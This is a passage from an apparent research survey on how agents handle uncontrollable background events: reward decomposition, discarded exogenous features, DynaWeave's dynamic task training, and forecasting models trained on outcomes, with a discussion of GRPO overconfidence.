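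Replaying recorded events can give the wrong answer if the agent's action caused them. If the rival cuts its price only in response to the agent, keeping the rival's recorded price fixed still gives an effect of 15, when the true average effect is 9. The method also improves learning from the past more directly than it improves forecasts, because the agent still has to estimate how likely the rival is to cut its price next week.

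### What the agent can and cannot control

Reinforcement learning researchers want to separate background events from the effects of actions because background events make rewards noisy, which slows learning. Dietterich and colleagues worked on this problem in a mobile phone network, where the reward was higher when fewer users had a slow connection. The agent could influence when phones switched frequency, but the number of people using the network also strongly affected the reward.

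They split the state into an uncontrollable part x and a remaining part e, so that

P(x′, e′ | x, e, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | x, e, a)

The next value of x depends only on its current value, while the next value of e can depend on everything. The algorithms search past data for combinations of measurements that behave like x and predict the reward from x alone. They subtract that prediction from the actual reward, and the agent learns from the remainder. In a simulation based on data from 105 network cells, the agent finished learning after 165 steps. An ordinary learner had achieved 73% of that improvement by then and needed another 90 steps to catch up.

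The method in this experiment removed the uncontrollable part of the state only from the reward. The agent could still see that part, so it could choose a different setting when the network was busy. Removing it from the agent's view as well is riskier. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) describes a method for finding the smallest part of the state whose changes depend on the agent's actions, but notes that this part is generally not enough to solve a task.

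Discarding an uncontrollable feature is harmful when the feature affects which action is best. For a driver, the four possibilities look like this:

| | Does not affect the best action | Affects the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Driver can control it | Volume of the radio | Speed of the car |
| Driver cannot control it | Shape of the clouds | Color of the traffic light |

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested a case like the traffic light. A small, randomly changing patch in an image determined which action would earn a reward. Models that learned only to predict their own future internal representations discarded the patch. A classifier given those representations identified the patch's state about 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Making the representations larger hardly helped. When training also included rewards,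 the classifier was right 100% of the time. With rewards labeled on only 2% of the steps, it was right 77% of the time.

The patch was as unpredictable as a coin toss, and in a further test the models kept information about it when it became more predictable. The experiment therefore shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is. When it happens, a reminder cannot help because the model no longer has the information.

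A safer approach is to model the uncontrollable part of the environment separately and still use it in decisions. *Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) does this for driving by predicting the movements of other vehicles and combining them with the car's own state. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (2023) extends the system to cases where the agent's actions occasionally affect the uncontrollable part, as when another driver brakes in response.

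### Training on tasks that change

DynaWeave, which Yang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, addresses the problem of static practice environments. It converts existing tasks into ones that change while the agent works:

1. A language model proposes changes that could plausibly affect the task. The user might change the request, a room might become unavailable, or a typhoon warning might make a flight unwise.
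2. The system turns each proposal into an event with definite effects and conditions, and decides how much to tell the agent about it. Automatic checks and a separate review remove events that are implausible or have no meaningful effect on the task.
3. It arranges the events so that each follows any event it depends on. For example, a service can recover only after it has failed.
4. During the task, an event occurs after a particular action, at a set time on a simulated clock, or at random with a set probability.
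5. The system updates the checks that decide whether the agent has succeeded. If the user moves a meeting from 15:30 to 16:00, the check changes to 16:00. If the meeting room becomes unavailable, the required time stays the same, because the user has not agreed to another one.

Before using the new checks, the system confirms that they match the originals when no event occurs. In the strictest tests, the new checks must also reject a solution that ignores the event and accept one that adapts to it.

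A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then attempted the tasks. Yang and colleagues collected 2,095 of its verified attempts, from 36 environments, and trained three smaller models to imitate them. They tested the smaller models on three benchmarks not used in training. In CostBench, an agent plans travel using tools with different costs, while prices, preferences or the available tools change. The other two, described earlier, are ToolMaze, which tests agents with faulty tools, and Gaia2, which tests them on a simulated phone. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed before and after training.

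| Test | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CostBench | 3.0 → 70.3 | 72.4 → 90.8 | 86.8 → 92.4 |
| ToolMaze, no fault | 42.5 → 53.3 | 57.3 → 65.0 | 64.8 → 66.3 |
| ToolMaze, average with faults | 12.1 → 22.2 | 21.3 → 25.4 | 26.4 → 28.3 |
| Gaia2, Adaptability | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 2.1 |
| Gaia2, Time | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 1.0 |

Much of the improvement probably has little to do with handling unexpected events. The smallest model's invalid tool calls on CostBench fell from 19.8% to 0.2%, so it had mainly learned to use the tools correctly. On ToolMaze, the 4B model improved more on tasks without faults than on tasks with them. Imitating a stronger model on unchanging tasks might have produced similar gains, but the study did not test this.

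A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the events themselves helped. Yang and colleagues trained one version of the 4B model on 1,048 attempts that included every kind of event, and another on 1,048 attempts that left out changes to the environment, such as a room becoming unavailable. On ToolMaze tasks without faults, the two versions performed almost equally, at 61.8% and 61.0%. On tasks with faults, the version trained on every kind of event completed 24.1%, compared with 19.1% for the other. The two training sets also covered different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

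Yang and colleagues suggest that the models may have scored near zero on Gaia2's Adaptability and Time categories because their training lacked the kinds of change in those tests. But these models may simply be too weak for the benchmark. Even after training, the 9B model completed only 10.4% of Gaia2's Execution tasks, which do not focus on adapting to change.

DynaWeave's selection of events could also create a new bias. Because the system removes events that don't matter, an agent may learn that something important nearly always goes wrong. Training on successful attempts could have the opposite effect, because a careless attempt can succeed when a possible event happens not to occur. To learn how likely changes are, an agent needs examples that include failed attempts and in which changes happen at realistic rates.

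### Training forecasters on outcomes

Researchers have trained other models directly on forecasting questions whose answers are now known. Under a scoring rule such as the Brier score, a model does best on average by giving the true probability, so this training penalizes neglect of background events even though luck affects each outcome.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B in this way. Its Brier score improved by 27%, and its calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, halved. It also outperformed a model seven times its size. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates training questions from daily news instead of relying on the limited supply from betting markets.

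*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) lets models practice searching for evidence as well. The environment contains 1,568 past Polymarket events and 18.8 million news articles. A model forecasts the same event on several dates and can search only articles published by each date. All 12 models tested did better with the search tools than without them, but none matched the market's forecasts.

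The researchers also trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate a larger model's research and forecasts. On 230 later events, its Brier score fell from 0.924 to 0.749. This version of the score adds the errors for every possible answer, so it runs higher than the scores in earlier sections. Giving every answer equal probability would have scored 0.771, so the model was worse than uniform guessing before training and slightly better after it. The market scored 0.498. The trained model also used its tools 3.7 times per forecast, up from 1.4, so part of the gain may come from looking up more information.

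*AlphaBet* (2026) builds on Forecast-Dojo by rewarding forecasts according to what happened, rather than training the model to imitate. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Do Your Own Research*, using their own set of more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. Their model's calibration improved by 30–40%, while its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. On 265 questions it scored 0.254, nearly the same as Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about 5% of the cost.

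The choice of training algorithm can undo these benefits. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that a popular algorithm called GRPO made models highly overconfident about events that involve chance, while two other algorithms did not. GRPO generates several answers to each question, compares their rewards, and rescales the differences to a standard size.

Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and a model's forecasts are all close to 70%. With a logarithmic score, each occurrence should push the forecast up in proportion to 1/0.7, and each non-occurrence should push it down in proportion to 1/0.3. Over 100 events, the pushes balance, since 70/0.7 = 30/0.3. GRPO's rescaling makes every push about the same size, so 70 pushes up outweigh 30 pushes down and the forecast drifts toward 100%. The model ends up ignoring whatever prevents the event in the other 30% of cases. Afifi and colleagues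 used GRPO and still improved their model's calibration, so this does not always happen.

### Better forecasts or better reactions

DynaWeave's results show that agents react better to change, but this does not mean they predict it better, since an agent can replace a lost room without having expected to lose it. The forecasting studies do show better predictions, but only for events the model has no part in, such as elections and company announcements.

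None of these results shows that training made an agent better at forecasting the consequences of its own plans. Fine-tuning on Diplomacy and Polymarket logs comes closest, but the actions came from the players and traders in those logs, and the trained models still overestimated how well plans would work.

DynaWeave could be adapted to train this skill. Some of its events occur at random with a probability that the developer sets, so the correct forecast is known or can be calculated. An agent could practice on many tasks with the same kinds of event, estimate its plan's chance of success before each attempt, and receive a score for both the forecast and the result.

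If an agent became less overconfident after such training, that would not be enough to show it had learned to consider background events. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the probability that a venture would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. Fourteen leaned toward optimism. The paper also compared 11 models before and after they were trained as chat assistants, and found that this training determined whether a model was optimistic or pessimistic, with opposite effects in different model families. Training can therefore lower an agent's forecasts just by making it more pessimistic, so a test would again need to include hotels where guests often cancel.
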